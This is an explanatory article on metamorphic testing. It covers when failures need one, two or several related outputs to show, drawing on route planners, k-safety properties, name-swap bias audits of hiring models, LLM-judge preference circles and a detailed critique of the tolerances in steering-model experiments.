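# Testing related inputs together or one at a time: which failures only a group shows, and what the tests cost

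## Single inputs, pairs and groups: how the tests work

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and deciding whether the outputs are right. Most tests check one output at a time. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running a program on several related inputs and judging the outputs together, which reveals some errors that checking each output separately would miss.

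Suppose a route planner covers five towns on a ring road. It gives the shortest distance from A to B as 120 km, by way of C and D, from A to C as 10 km, and from C to B as 50 km. Each answer looks plausible alone and is the length of a route that exists. But driving from A to C and then from C to B takes only 60 km, so the shortest distance from A to B cannot be 120 km.

The towns are invented, but the bug behind the 120 km is one that Chen and colleagues used as an example in 1998. The program works outwards from the starting point, always moving to the nearest place it has not yet visited, and stores a distance for every place still to come. A correct program changes a stored distance only when it finds a shorter way. The faulty one overwrites it every time. Suppose the roads measure 10 km (A–C), 100 km (C–D), 10 km (D–B), 20 km (B–E) and 20 km (E–A). From A the program moves to C, finds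 no road from C to E, and so wipes out the 20 km it had stored for E. That loses the short way to B, which runs through E. Working the faulty program through by hand gives these answers:

| Query | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 120 km | 40 km |
| B to A | 120 km | 40 km |
| A to C | 10 km | 10 km |
| C to B | 50 km | 50 km |
| A to D | 110 km | 50 km |
| D to B | 10 km | 10 km |

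### The oracle problem

The right-hand column is a *test oracle*, which is any way of deciding whether an output is correct. With that column available, nobody would need a clever test. William Howden's 1981 list of oracles, which DevelopSense quotes, includes tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements. When none of these will do, the oracle is a person who looks at the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats the cost of that person's time as a separate problem.

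The *oracle problem* arises when no oracle exists, or when one exists but costs too much to use. On a ring of five towns anyone can find the shortest route by eye. If every town has a road to every other, the number of possible routes between two of N towns is e·(N − 2)!, rounded down, a formula that Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, use to make the point. For 20 towns that comes to about 17 quadrillion. (Shortest paths are a teaching example, admittedly. A second route planner, written independently, would serve as a fairly good oracle.)

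With other systems, testers often cannot tell whether an output is correct. Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*, imagine two driving systems behind the same car, one steering 10 degrees to the right and the other going straight. Often nobody can determine which decision is better, or whether both are fine. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, explain that this problem is severe for language models because a question, a coding task or a conversation usually has many acceptable answers, and people cannot label enough of them by hand.

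Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct value of each one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with the sine function. Because sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a tester can compute sin(12) and sin(π − 12) and conclude that the program is wrong if they differ, without knowing the sine of 12.

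### One relation, step by step

A *metamorphic relation* is a property that must hold among the outputs of several related inputs if the system is correct. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), formally defines it as a relation R over a sequence of at least two inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The requirement that every sine lie between −1 and 1 can expose a faulty program, such as one that returns 1.3, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one input at a time.

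Liu and colleagues set out the procedure in six steps. On the ring road it goes as follows.

1. The tester finds a relation. For any three towns, distance(A,C) + distance(C,B) must be at least distance(A,B), because going through C is one of the ways of getting from A to B.
2. The tester picks a *source input*, the starting point of the test. Here it is the road map with the query "A to B".
3. The program runs on the source input and returns 120 km. One run on one input is an *execution*, the basic unit of cost.
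4. From the source input the tester derives the *follow-up inputs* that the relation calls for, "A to C" and "C to B". A source input with its follow-up inputs, all that one check of one relation needs, is a *metamorphic group*.
5. The program runs on the follow-up inputs and returns 10 km and 50 km.
6. The tester puts the outputs into the relation. 10 + 50 = 60, which is less than 120, and the relation fails.

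Such a breach is a *violation*. It establishes that at least one of the three answers is wrong, without establishing which. (In this case the two follow-up answers are correct and the source answer is the bad one.)

A pass establishes much less than a failure. If the tester had gone through D instead of C, the program would have returned 110 km and 10 km, which add up to exactly 120. The relation would hold even though two of the three answers are wrong, because the same mistake affects both sides of the comparison. So a tester wants many groups and more than one relation. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. The review adds that most experiments of this sort cover only one application domain or small and medium-sized programs.

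The 1998 report used a stricter form of the route relation. The tester picks a town on the route the program has just returned, and the two parts must add up to exactly the whole. This form also catches parts that add up to too much, which the "at least" form does not. But the tester cannot write the follow-up inputs until the program has produced the source output. The definition allows this, since follow-up inputs may depend on source outputs as well as source inputs.

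Relations between distances on a map are exact, so any violation is a real error. Most relations for driving systems and language models hold only approximately, so the tester has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest difference between outputs that still passes the check. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, flew two simulated drones along separate 100-metre paths and back again, and required each drone's two flight times to agree within 3 seconds. Once they differed by about 7 seconds because a drone was slow to register that it had reached its waypoint. The experimenters attributed this to an overloaded computer, raised the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no more violations. That may well have been the right decision, but a navigation error that caused a 9-second difference would now go unnoticed.

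A test can be wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names using terms from decision theory. In a miss, the test passes a program that did something wrong, and in a false alarm, it fails a program that behaved properly. A violation therefore counts as a *fault* only once someone has confirmed that it is a real error in the system. The *precision* of a test is the share of reported violations that prove to be faults. Published figures often include violations that no one has confirmed. *AutoMT* (2025), a framework for testing driving systems, reports a "safety violation rate", which is the proportion of follow-up cases that break a relation, and treats each violation as an indicator of danger. This rate does not measure how many of the violations are faults.

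### Three levels of judgement

A *per-input check* judges one input-output pair without looking at any other. It may compare the output with a reference answer, rely on a person's judgment, or test a property that every correct output has. For the route planner, the easy property to check is that the returned route uses only roads on the map. The 120 km answer passes because every road in A–C–D–B is on the map.

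A *pair check* compares exactly two outputs, usually a source and a follow-up. The standard one for undirected maps is reversal: the distance from B to A must equal the distance from A to B. For A and B the faulty planner passes this too, with 120 km in both directions, because at either end the nearest town lies on the long way round. (Reversal does catch the bug elsewhere on the same map: the planner gives C to B as 50 km, but B to C as 110 km.)

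For language models, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels the mood of a sentence. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, and the tester can check this without deciding what the label ought to be. This is useful because a computer can make and compare thousands of such pairs. In this example, though, the pair check reveals nothing that a reader couldn't find by labeling each sentence, and a model that wrongly labels both sentences negative still passes.

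A *sequence-level check* judges three or more related outputs together, or compares several metamorphic groups with each other. The relation among A, B and C is one such check, and it exposes the wrong answer for A to B, which reversing that query did not. A similar case arises when language models judge other models' answers. A judge may prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each verdict might be defensible, but no ranking fits all three. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circles in all four of its scenarios with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models are now old, but the same check can be applied to newer ones.

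Luu and colleagues proposed comparing whole groups. Their steering tests compare the response to a red car ahead with the response to a blue one, even when each response passes its own pair check. Whether a comparison counts as a group check or a pair check depends partly on how the tester writes the relation. Liu and colleagues later made the same comparison a pair check by using the red-car image as the source and the image with another colour as the follow-up.

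A program can pass the tests on pairs and groups and still fail a test on a single input. A planner that returns 0 km for every query satisfies reversal, and it also satisfies the three-town relation, since 0 + 0 is at least 0. Checking one answer is enough to expose the error. Metamorphic tests also work beyond toy examples. *Metamorphic Testing of Navigation Software* (2018) applied them to the Google Maps app, its web service and its graphical interface, and detected several real bugs.

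### Two words that mislead

Published studies use "individual" in different ways, so anyone weighing a claim that group tests beat individual ones has to find out which meaning applies. In the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, and again in Zheng and colleagues, an individual test checks a single output against an oracle or a ground truth. In Luu and colleagues, an individual test already checks a pair, because it consists of one metamorphic group, a source image with one follow-up, as in the earlier driving tool DeepTest. A result showing that their sequences uncover more than individual groups therefore does not show how either would compare with a well-labelled test set.

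Test counts can also mislead. Segura and colleagues call a source and its follow-up together one "metamorphic test case", so a hundred such cases can mean two hundred executions.

The word "sequence" can also mislead, because it often refers to independent runs that the tester has put in order. Luu and colleagues paste a car into a road image 400 pixels left of centre, then 300, and so on across to the right. The order helps the tester see at which position of the car the steering goes wrong. If the system has no memory, running the images in reverse order or on different days doesn't change the outputs.

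A conversation with a chatbot is a sequence in a stronger sense. The system keeps what came before, so the third answer may depend on the first two messages, and changing their order changes the test. Barr and colleagues distinguish such a sequence from independent runs by counting a reset, which returns the system to its starting state, as a stimulus in its own right. They write two independent runs as reset, input, reset, input. Without the second reset, the test is about what the system remembers from the first input.

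It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system processes each input independently. Two of the three steering models that Luu and colleagues tested contain recurrent networks, which can carry information from one image to the next, and two of the six driving systems in *AutoMT* take in several frames at once. If such a system keeps its state between test images, a difference between two outputs may come from the previous image rather than from the car that the tester added. Resetting the system before every run rules this out, and repeating the runs in shuffled order is an easy way to check for the problem.

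Even when a language model starts every prompt afresh, other prompts can slightly affect its answers. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how models handle sentences that refer to themselves in a circle, reran some of its items one at a time instead of in batches (groups of prompts that the hardware processes together). Among the circular items, the label "inconsistent" was gained in four cases and lost in five. When the experimenters ran one item alone a second time, all four models repeated their answers token for token, which suggests that the other prompts in the batch caused the changes. The study's main result held in the rerun. The effect is a bigger problem for a pair check on single answers, because other prompts in the batch can cause the two prompts being compared to get different labels.

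## Deciding whether a failure needs more than one input to show

It took three answers to expose the faulty route planner on the trip from A to B. Two were enough for the trip from C to B, because the planner gave a longer distance for the return. A tester with a correct table of distances would have needed only one. The number therefore depends on what the tester already knows as well as on the bug. Before building a group test, it helps to ask how many outputs a tester must compare to prove the failure. If one is enough, a group test takes more work and may have no benefit.

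### Properties of one run and of many

Computer security has exact terms for this. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace* as the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. A *trace property* is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. For example, a trace property might require that a program never write to the network after it has read a file. An inspector can check the runs one at a time, in any order, and reject the system at the first bad one.

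A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's runs taken together. For example, a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under a second is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the others are. It would be a trace property if it applied to the mean response time within each run separately.

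Nobody can watch every run, so a tester wants to know whether a few runs can settle the matter. A property is a *k-safety* property if, whenever a system breaks it, there are at most k runs, each observed for a finite time, that no acceptable system could produce together. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, put it more briefly, as the absence of a bad interaction between any k traces. Once a tester has found those runs, no later run can excuse them. (Every 2-safety property is also a 3-safety property, so the interesting number is the smallest k.)

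*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a bank's credit model. The rule that a person with no income gets no loan is a 1-safety property, since a single decision can break it. Another rule is that a rejected applicant must still be rejected if their income then falls, and it takes two decisions to break. A third property, for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft on uneven ground, takes 20 runs. Lowering the ground gives the program more time, so it should not land successfully less often. Because the engines fire with some randomness, the test plays ten landings from each of two starting positions and compares the number of successes. Each pair of landings shares a random seed, so that chance can't make the easier one harder.

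Here k is the number of times the model runs, which may be smaller than the number of inputs in the specification. Another of their tests adds the complaints from a second hotel review to the first, making a third review that the model should not rate as more positive than the first. The specification includes all three reviews, but the model runs on only the first and third.

For some properties, no fixed number of runs k is enough to show every failure. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never, over all its runs, output every share. If each run outputs one share, a breach takes k runs. A policy that covers secrets with any number of shares therefore has no fixed k, although each breach is still finite. No finite set of runs can refute a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because enough quick responses later could always bring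 the mean down. Properties that require some other run to exist pose a similar problem, because the missing run may be one that nobody has tried. Beutner and Finkbeiner use proof for these properties.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of k copies running side by side. Whether a test counts as a single test or a group test therefore depends partly on how the system is described, since a tester can treat the k copies as one system and the group as one input. The original system runs the same number of times either way.

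### Two outputs: a changed name

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) begins with a hiring model that reads two résumés, identical except for the names "James Smith" and "Jamal Washington". It recommends James for an interview, citing a strong technical background that both candidates have. The failure is the difference between the two decisions, so a reviewer who saw only one of them might find nothing wrong with it, particularly if the candidate was borderline.

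With scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, a tester can see how large the difference is. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who scored 28.1 and did not advance. When the auditing method neutralized the features that stood in for protected characteristics such as sex, age and race, the same applicant scored 66.3 and advanced.

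*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the name-swap design to a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names received substantially different callback rates. The paper also notes that a name rarely signals only one attribute, since it can suggest ancestry, class and much else. So different decisions for two names can prove that the name mattered, but not which association was responsible.

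Some relations require two outputs to differ. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for pages that a website links to for one user but not for another. The test requests such a page as each user in turn. If both get the same page, the second user has probably reached something they were not meant to see. The second request alone would be enough if testers had a complete list of who may see what, but large websites often have no such list. The paper's relations found 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities in Jenkins and Joomla, two widely used web systems.

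All this assumes that the system gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Suppose a model recommends a borderline applicant in 97 runs out of 100. Two runs on exactly the same résumé will then disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), with no change of name at all. Basu and Chakraborty estimated this noise with 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. Changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average across 11 models. One flipped pair from such a model is weak evidence of bias. (Changing the credentials of the source behind an investment case flipped 22.6% of recommendations, which is well above the noise.)

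Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, measured the noise more directly by having four models summarize résumés under eight names and running every version twice. Summaries for different names shared slightly fewer words than two summaries for the same name, so the names had a small effect beyond the noise. In a simulated hiring decision based on the summaries, the effect favoured no group consistently. An audit that compares only group averages could miss it, even though it changes the outcome for individual applicants.

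For a system with random answers, the requirement is that the *probability* of a recommendation doesn't depend on the name. As with the mean response time, no finite number of runs can refute this with certainty, so the tester needs enough pairs to make chance an implausible explanation. Large audits have had different results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and others, which ran several hundred thousand prompts about jobs and found that equally qualified candidates got different hiring and salary recommendations depending on their names. Two audits from 2026 found no clear overall effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.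 *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tried 80 Indian names on each résumé and found no overall difference in scores, although some combinations of model and job may show one.

A tester who wants to compare two outputs should also give each application its own prompt, because putting both in one prompt produces a single output and tests something else. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when the two applications differed only in race or only in a hobby, the models rated them as tied every time. The models also nearly always identified a transparent audit as an audit.

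### Three outputs and more: circles

The judge described earlier prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two of these verdicts fit a ranking. The first and second fit A, B, C; the second and third fit B, C, A; and the first and third fit C, A, B. It takes all three verdicts to show that no ranking exists, and none of them is more suspect than the others.

A circle of four (A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A) takes four verdicts to expose, since any three of them fit a ranking. If the judge also compares A with C and must pick a winner, the verdicts will contain a circle of three. It consists of A, C and D if A wins, and A, B and C if C wins. Any longer circle can be shortened the same way, so a tester who has a verdict on every pair needs to check only triples. Judging every pair takes more comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs, but a circle through all ten needs only ten.

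Yes-or-no answers about plain facts can clash in a similar way. The mathematician Ernst Specker illustrated this in 1960 with a parable that Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010) retell in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes, each of which may contain a gem. Whichever two boxes a suitor opens on the seer's orders, one is full and the other empty. Any two boxes can differ like this, but all three can't differ from one another, because each is either full or empty, so at least two must be alike.

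The same contradiction can arise with three voters instead of boxes. Suppose a chatbot says, in three separate conversations, that Ann and Ben voted differently on a yes-or-no question, that Ben and Carl did, and that Ann and Carl did. If the first two answers are true, Ann and Carl voted the same way, so at least one of the three answers is false. A chatbot can still give all three, since it need not assume the same votes in each conversation. In the parable, the contradiction stays hidden because nobody can open the third box, but a tester can ask the chatbot the third question.

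There is no upper limit to the size of group that a failure may require. Liang and colleagues extend the parable to a ring of boxes in which the suitors may open only neighbours. If the number of boxes is odd, neighbours cannot all differ, but if one pair is exempt, all the others can. *Contextuality* (2020) describes a version that works for any length, the *liar cycle*. It is a list of N statements in which each reads "the next statement is true", except for the last, which reads "the first statement is false". In symbols:

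x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ = xₙ, xₙ = not x₁

Delete any one of these equations and the rest have a solution. Together they have none. (Probabilities for related events obey limits of the same kind.)

Relations in ordinary software can also be large. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, a study of how to choose test groups, give one for the sine function that takes five runs:

sin(x + y) = sin(x) · sin(90° − y) + sin(y) · sin(90° − x)

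The tester picks x and y, and the relation determines the other three angles. Each group therefore takes five executions, so a budget of 30 allows only six groups. A sine program that breaks this relation may also break a smaller one, such as sin(−x) = −sin(x), which takes only two executions to test. It therefore makes sense to try the small relations first.

### Tolerances that add up

Relations between numbers usually come with a tolerance, and tolerances accumulate. Suppose each of two follow-up outputs, f₁ and f₂, may differ from the source output s by 0.12. Then

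|f₁ − f₂| ≤ |f₁ − s| + |s − f₂| ≤ 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24

and two follow-ups that both pass can be 0.24 apart.

The figure of 0.12 comes from Luu and colleagues, who use it to argue for comparing groups. On a steering scale from −1 (right) to 1 (left), one of their models gave 0.02 for an empty road, 0.02 with a red car ahead and −0.09 with a blue one. Both cars pass the pair check against the empty road, but changing the car's colour from red to blue changes the steering from slightly left to slightly right. Luu and colleagues present this change as one that only comparing the two groups reveals.

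The arithmetic doesn't quite support them. The red-car and blue-car outputs differ by 0.11, so that comparison also passes at 0.12. It fails only under a stricter threshold, which Luu and colleagues do use in their experiments. They divide the difference between groups by four and flag any result above 0.02 (or, in a second setting, above zero), so a steering difference of more than 0.08 is enough to fail. But the blue-car output also differs from the empty-road output by 0.11, so an ordinary pair check with a tolerance of 0.08 would have caught the failure without the red car.

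A different set of numbers would support their point. If the empty road gave 0, the red car 0.11 and the blue car −0.11, each car would pass when compared with the empty road at a tolerance of 0.12, but the two cars would be 0.22 apart and fail when compared with each other. Even then, the red and blue outputs are enough to prove the failure without the empty road, and a tester who cared about colour could have compared the two cars from the start.

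In a chain of n steps, each within a tolerance e, the first and last outputs can differ by up to n × e. Moving a pasted car across the road in eight steps, with a tolerance of 0.12 at each, lets the steering drift by up to 0.96, almost half of the scale. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the first and last outputs should agree. A car on the far left may call for different steering from one on the far right, but the eighth rewording of a question should still get the same answer as the original. Where the first and last outputs should agree, a test can compare them directly, and the outputs in between help only to find where the change happened.

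If the ends differ by more than n × e, at least one step must have exceeded e, so checking the ends with a tolerance of n × e adds nothing to checking every step. To keep the ends within 0.12 by step checks alone, a tester with eight steps would have to allow only 0.015 for each, and small harmless differences would cause false alarms. *DeepTest* (2017) describes this trade-off for steering, where there is usually no single correct angle. Tight relations produce many false alarms, while loose ones miss faults. As a compromise, it bases the tolerance on the model's ordinary error. The squared difference between the angles for an original image and its follow-up may be at most λ times the mean squared error on the original images, for a λ that the tester sets. Two follow-ups of the same image can then both pass with angles twice the permitted distance apart, which makes their squared difference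 four times the limit.

### What a violation proves

Let f(x) be the correct output on input x, and P(x) the program's actual output. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) calls a metamorphic relation a necessary property, meaning that correct outputs always satisfy it. If P(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for every input in a group of n, then the relation holds. So if the relation fails, at least one of the n outputs is wrong.

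An oracle that supplies f(x) for every input and accepts nothing else would reject that output without looking at the others. Given the same n inputs, it catches every failure that the relation catches. It usually catches more, because wrong outputs can satisfy a relation, as 110 km and 10 km did on the ring road. Much the same is true of mathematical proof. According to *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022), you can prove a relation among n runs by working out exactly what the program computes and deriving the relation from that. Researchers have tended to reason about the runs together instead, which doesn't require a full description of what the program computes.

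The argument depends on every correct program satisfying the relation. Chen and colleagues noted in 1998, for instance, that reversing a route need not preserve its length on a map with one-way streets. When the length changes, a correct planner violates the relation. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) studies how to tell such cases from real faults and proposes a method for narrowing a relation to the inputs where it applies.

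Christakis and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate model could still violate one of their properties. They tested models that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, and one property was that adding felonies to a person's record should never lower the predicted risk. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in a dataset, and the altered records have no labels, so a model can be right about every real person and wrong about the altered records. The labels themselves might also break the rule, since real people with more felonies do sometimes reoffend less. Neither case contradicts the proof, because the oracle is incomplete in the first and the relation isn't necessary in the second.

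So judging outputs together can reveal more failures only where the oracle is missing, as with the website that has no list of who may see what, or partial, like the check that a route uses only roads on the map.

Extra inputs can expose a bug without any comparison of their outputs, though with a partial oracle it is easy to credit the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty search program that looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. Their method then runs it on the two neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, and exposes the bug because the program returns −1, the code for "not in the list", both times. Since both numbers are in the list, each −1 is wrong by itself, and checking the two outputs separately would also have exposed the bug.

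A pair check can also reject outputs that a tolerant oracle accepts one at a time. Suppose the oracle accepts any steering angle within 0.12 of a human driver's, and the driver steered straight ahead in two scenes. The oracle accepts 0.11 for one scene and −0.11 for the other, but a pair check that allows a difference of at most 0.12 rejects them because they differ by 0.22. If the oracle accepted only angles within 0.06 of the driver's, any two accepted angles would differ by at most 0.12, and the pair check would be redundant. In general, when both inputs have the same reference value, a pair check with tolerance t adds nothing to a per-input check with tolerance t/2 or less.

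There may be no f(x) to supply for the preference circle or the borderline job applicant, because either verdict on the applicant may be acceptable, and so may any one of the judge's three preferences. A more expensive oracle doesn't help here, since the requirement concerns only the combination. The three voters are different because somebody could look up how they voted, and a single false answer would then be enough to show the failure.

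### Always wrong in the same way

An *invariance check* requires the output to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A system that gives the same answer to every input passes all such checks, even if the answer is wrong. For example, a hiring model that rejects every applicant passes a check that changes only the applicant's name.

A constant error is just as hard to see. Suppose a steering model adds an unwanted amount b to every angle. The check compares (s + b) with (f + b), the two b's cancel, and the difference is s − f as before. A car that always pulls to the left by the same amount can therefore pass any number of these checks. Relations other than invariance can also miss errors. Like the planner that returns 0 km for every query, a sine program that always returns 0 satisfies the five-run relation, along with the other two that Zhou and colleagues give as examples. Checking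 a single known value, sin(90°) = 1, exposes the error. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) states that metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

Christakis and colleagues specified 30 properties, and the models in their experiments violated 24 of them. For four of the other six, the feature in question hardly ever affected the model's output, so the model had little chance of violating the property. One of those features was the size of a borrower's instalments relative to income, which a credit model arguably ought to take into account.

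Testers can guard against this by adding a few inputs with known answers, or relations that require the output to change. The website test requires such a change, so a site that returned the same page to everybody would fail it. For hiring, testers can improve the qualifications in a résumé and check whether the result changes. *Can AI Judge You?* did this and found that yes-or-no decisions were not sensitive enough to reflect relevant changes in a résumé. If a model that answers only yes or no passes a name swap, the result is hard to interpret until testers have also shown that the model responds to qualifications.

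Counting outputs in this way suggests where to start:

| Failure | Fewest outputs that prove it | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong, and the tester can tell | 1 | Per-input check |
| Every input gets the same wrong answer | 1 | Per-input check on a case with a known answer |
| An irrelevant detail changes the answer | 2, or many pairs if answers vary between runs | Pair check, plus reruns of the unchanged input |
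| Small permitted steps add up to a large change | 2 (the first and the last) | Pair check on the two ends |
| Three preferences form a circle, or three yes-or-no answers cannot all be true | 3 | Sequence-level check |
| A detector finds an object, loses it and finds it again | 3 | Sequence-level check |
| A circle of n answers contains no smaller contradiction | n | Sequence-level check on the whole circle |
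| The average over all runs is too high | No finite number | Statistical estimate |

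## Testing along an ordered series of inputs: the steering experiments

The red and blue cars come from a series of experiments on software that steers a car from camera images. Most of the models tested placed well in a 2016 competition held by the online school Udacity. Each model takes an image of the road and returns one number, the steering angle, on a scale from −1 (25 degrees to the right) to 1 (25 degrees to the left). A difference of 0.04 is one degree.

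### The pair check that came first

The experimenters behind *DeepTest* took three of these models, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. They blurred, shifted, rotated or brightened images of the road, or added rain or fog, and required the steering to stay roughly the same. Luu and colleagues describe this as a comparison of the model's two angles, before and after the change, and the idea did start that way. The rule behind the published results is different:

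(h − p′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here h is the human driver's angle for the original image, p′ is the model's angle for the altered image, and λ × MSE is the tolerance, a multiple λ of the model's usual mean squared error. The test doesn't compare the model's own angle for the original image with anything. It therefore checks each altered image on its own, using the human's angle for the original as the reference answer, and it needs a human label for every original image.

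This weakens one piece of evidence for the tool, the large error on the altered images that broke the rule. Their mean squared error was 0.41, against 0.035 for their originals. But an image breaks the rule when the model's steering is far from the human driver's, so these images were bound to have a large error. The originals' low error is more informative, because it means the model had steered well before the change.

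The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blurring, with the other settings fixed, it fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Across all changes and all three models, λ = 5 gave 6,339 errors, of which 4,112 came from Rambo in fog. The experimenters checked the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, a precision of about 98%. They call this inspection subjective, and they were grading their own tool, but the tolerance was also generous. Taking Chauffeur's reported error of 0.06 at face value, λ = 5 lets the model's angle differ from the human driver's by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees, and an angle that far off is usually a mistake. With the smaller error that Luu and colleagues measured for the same model, the limit would be about 5 degrees.

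Some changes to an image, such as a 30-degree rotation, call for different steering. To avoid counting correct responses to these as failures, the experimenters dropped any simple change that moved the model's average error too far from its usual level. But a change that the model handles badly on most images also moves the average error, so the filter can remove the tests that would reveal the model's worst weaknesses along with the unfair ones.

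### One car in nine places

Luu and colleagues wanted to learn more from such tests than a count of passes and failures. Their framework, SMART (for Sequential Metamorphic Testing), works like this:

1. The tester picks a feature of the scene, such as the position of another car.
2. The tester works out the range that the feature can take, here the width of the camera's view.
3. The tester divides the range into steps, coarse or fine depending on how much detail is wanted.
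4. For each step the tester builds one metamorphic group, which consists of the original image and a copy with the car pasted in at that position.

The tester then picks one group as the reference and compares the others with it.

The experiments used Chauffeur, Rambo and a third model, Autumn, with 5,615 images from a camera behind the windscreen. In the first series, a car driving ahead appears at nine positions, from 400 pixels left of centre to 400 pixels right. The second does the same with an oncoming car. The third has a red, a blue and a grey car in the same place, and the fourth adds snow at five strengths to a scene with a car. The reference is the centred car in the first two series, the red car in the third and the scene without snow in the fourth.

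For each group, let s be the steering angle for the source image and f the angle for the follow-up. The framework first computes the change that the pasted car caused, f − s, and does the same for the reference group, f* − s. It then takes a quarter of the difference between the two changes:

M = ¼ · |(f − s) − (f* − s)|

Each change lies between −2 and 2, so two changes can differ by at most 4, and the factor of one quarter keeps M between 0 and 1. If M exceeds a threshold θ, the behaviour counts as undesirable. Any deviation counts for colour and snow, but for the position series only a deviation towards the pasted car counts, leftward when the car is on the left and rightward when it is on the right.

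All the groups in a series share the same source image, so s cancels out and M is ¼ · |f − f*|. The comparison between groups is therefore a pair check on two follow-ups, and the steering on the empty road does not affect the verdict.

The order of the series doesn't affect the verdict either. The test compares the car at 300 pixels left with the centred car, not with its neighbours at 200 and 400 pixels. It also compares blue and grey only with red, not with each other. Luu and colleagues plot the results in order as a heat map, with time along the drive on one axis and the car's position on the other. A dark patch shows when, and at which car positions, a model goes wrong.

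A tester could use the order by requiring the steering angle to change in only one direction, whichever it is, as the pasted car moves from left to right. Angles of 0, 0.1 and 0 at three successive positions break this rule, though any two of them are compatible with it. The rule isn't among the SMART metrics, and a good driver might not follow it.

### Red and blue again

In the colour example, Autumn's steering didn't change when the red car appeared, but it moved by 0.11 for the blue one. The pair checks allowed a change of up to 0.12, or three degrees. The series check caught the blue car only because its limit was stricter, at 0.08, or two degrees, which is four times its threshold of 0.02.

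One might hope that some other tolerance would rescue the example. For the series to catch what the pairs miss at the same tolerance t, three things must hold at once:

|f₁ − s| ≤ t, |f₂ − s| ≤ t and |f₁ − f₂| > t

In the example, the red car's angle f₁ equals s exactly, so the second and third conditions both compare the same number, 0.11, with t. One requires it to be at most t and the other requires it to be greater than t, so no tolerance t can satisfy both.

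The conditions can hold when the two cars shift the steering in opposite directions, for instance by +0.10 and −0.10 at a tolerance t of 0.12. Comparing the cars then takes no extra executions, because the tester already has both outputs. But the comparison catches failures that the pair checks miss only when the two outputs differ by between t and 2t, since beyond 2t at least one of the pair checks also fails.

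A better argument for comparing red with blue, unrelated to sequences, is that this relation is safer to assume than the one between a car and an empty road. Two cars of different colours in the same place should get the same steering response, whatever the right response is. How pasting a car onto an empty road should affect the steering is much less clear. In their example, Luu and colleagues require the angle to stay nearly the same when a car appears ahead. Liu and colleagues, describing relations of this kind three years later, want the angle to change to avoid a collision. Both can be right, depending on the distance and the lane.

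### What the percentages measure

Luu and colleagues report the share of images with undesirable behaviour at two thresholds, zero and 0.02. They count straight roads only. The overall figures for each series are as follows, with the zero threshold first in each cell:

| Series | Chauffeur | Rambo | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a car ahead | 43.2% / 8.0% | 45.0% / 4.9% | 45.4% / 5.2% |
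| Position of an oncoming car | 35.5% / 13.2% | 46.5% / 5.2% | 47.8% / 6.6% |
| Colour of the car ahead | 75.9% / 18.9% | 75.8% / 0.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% |
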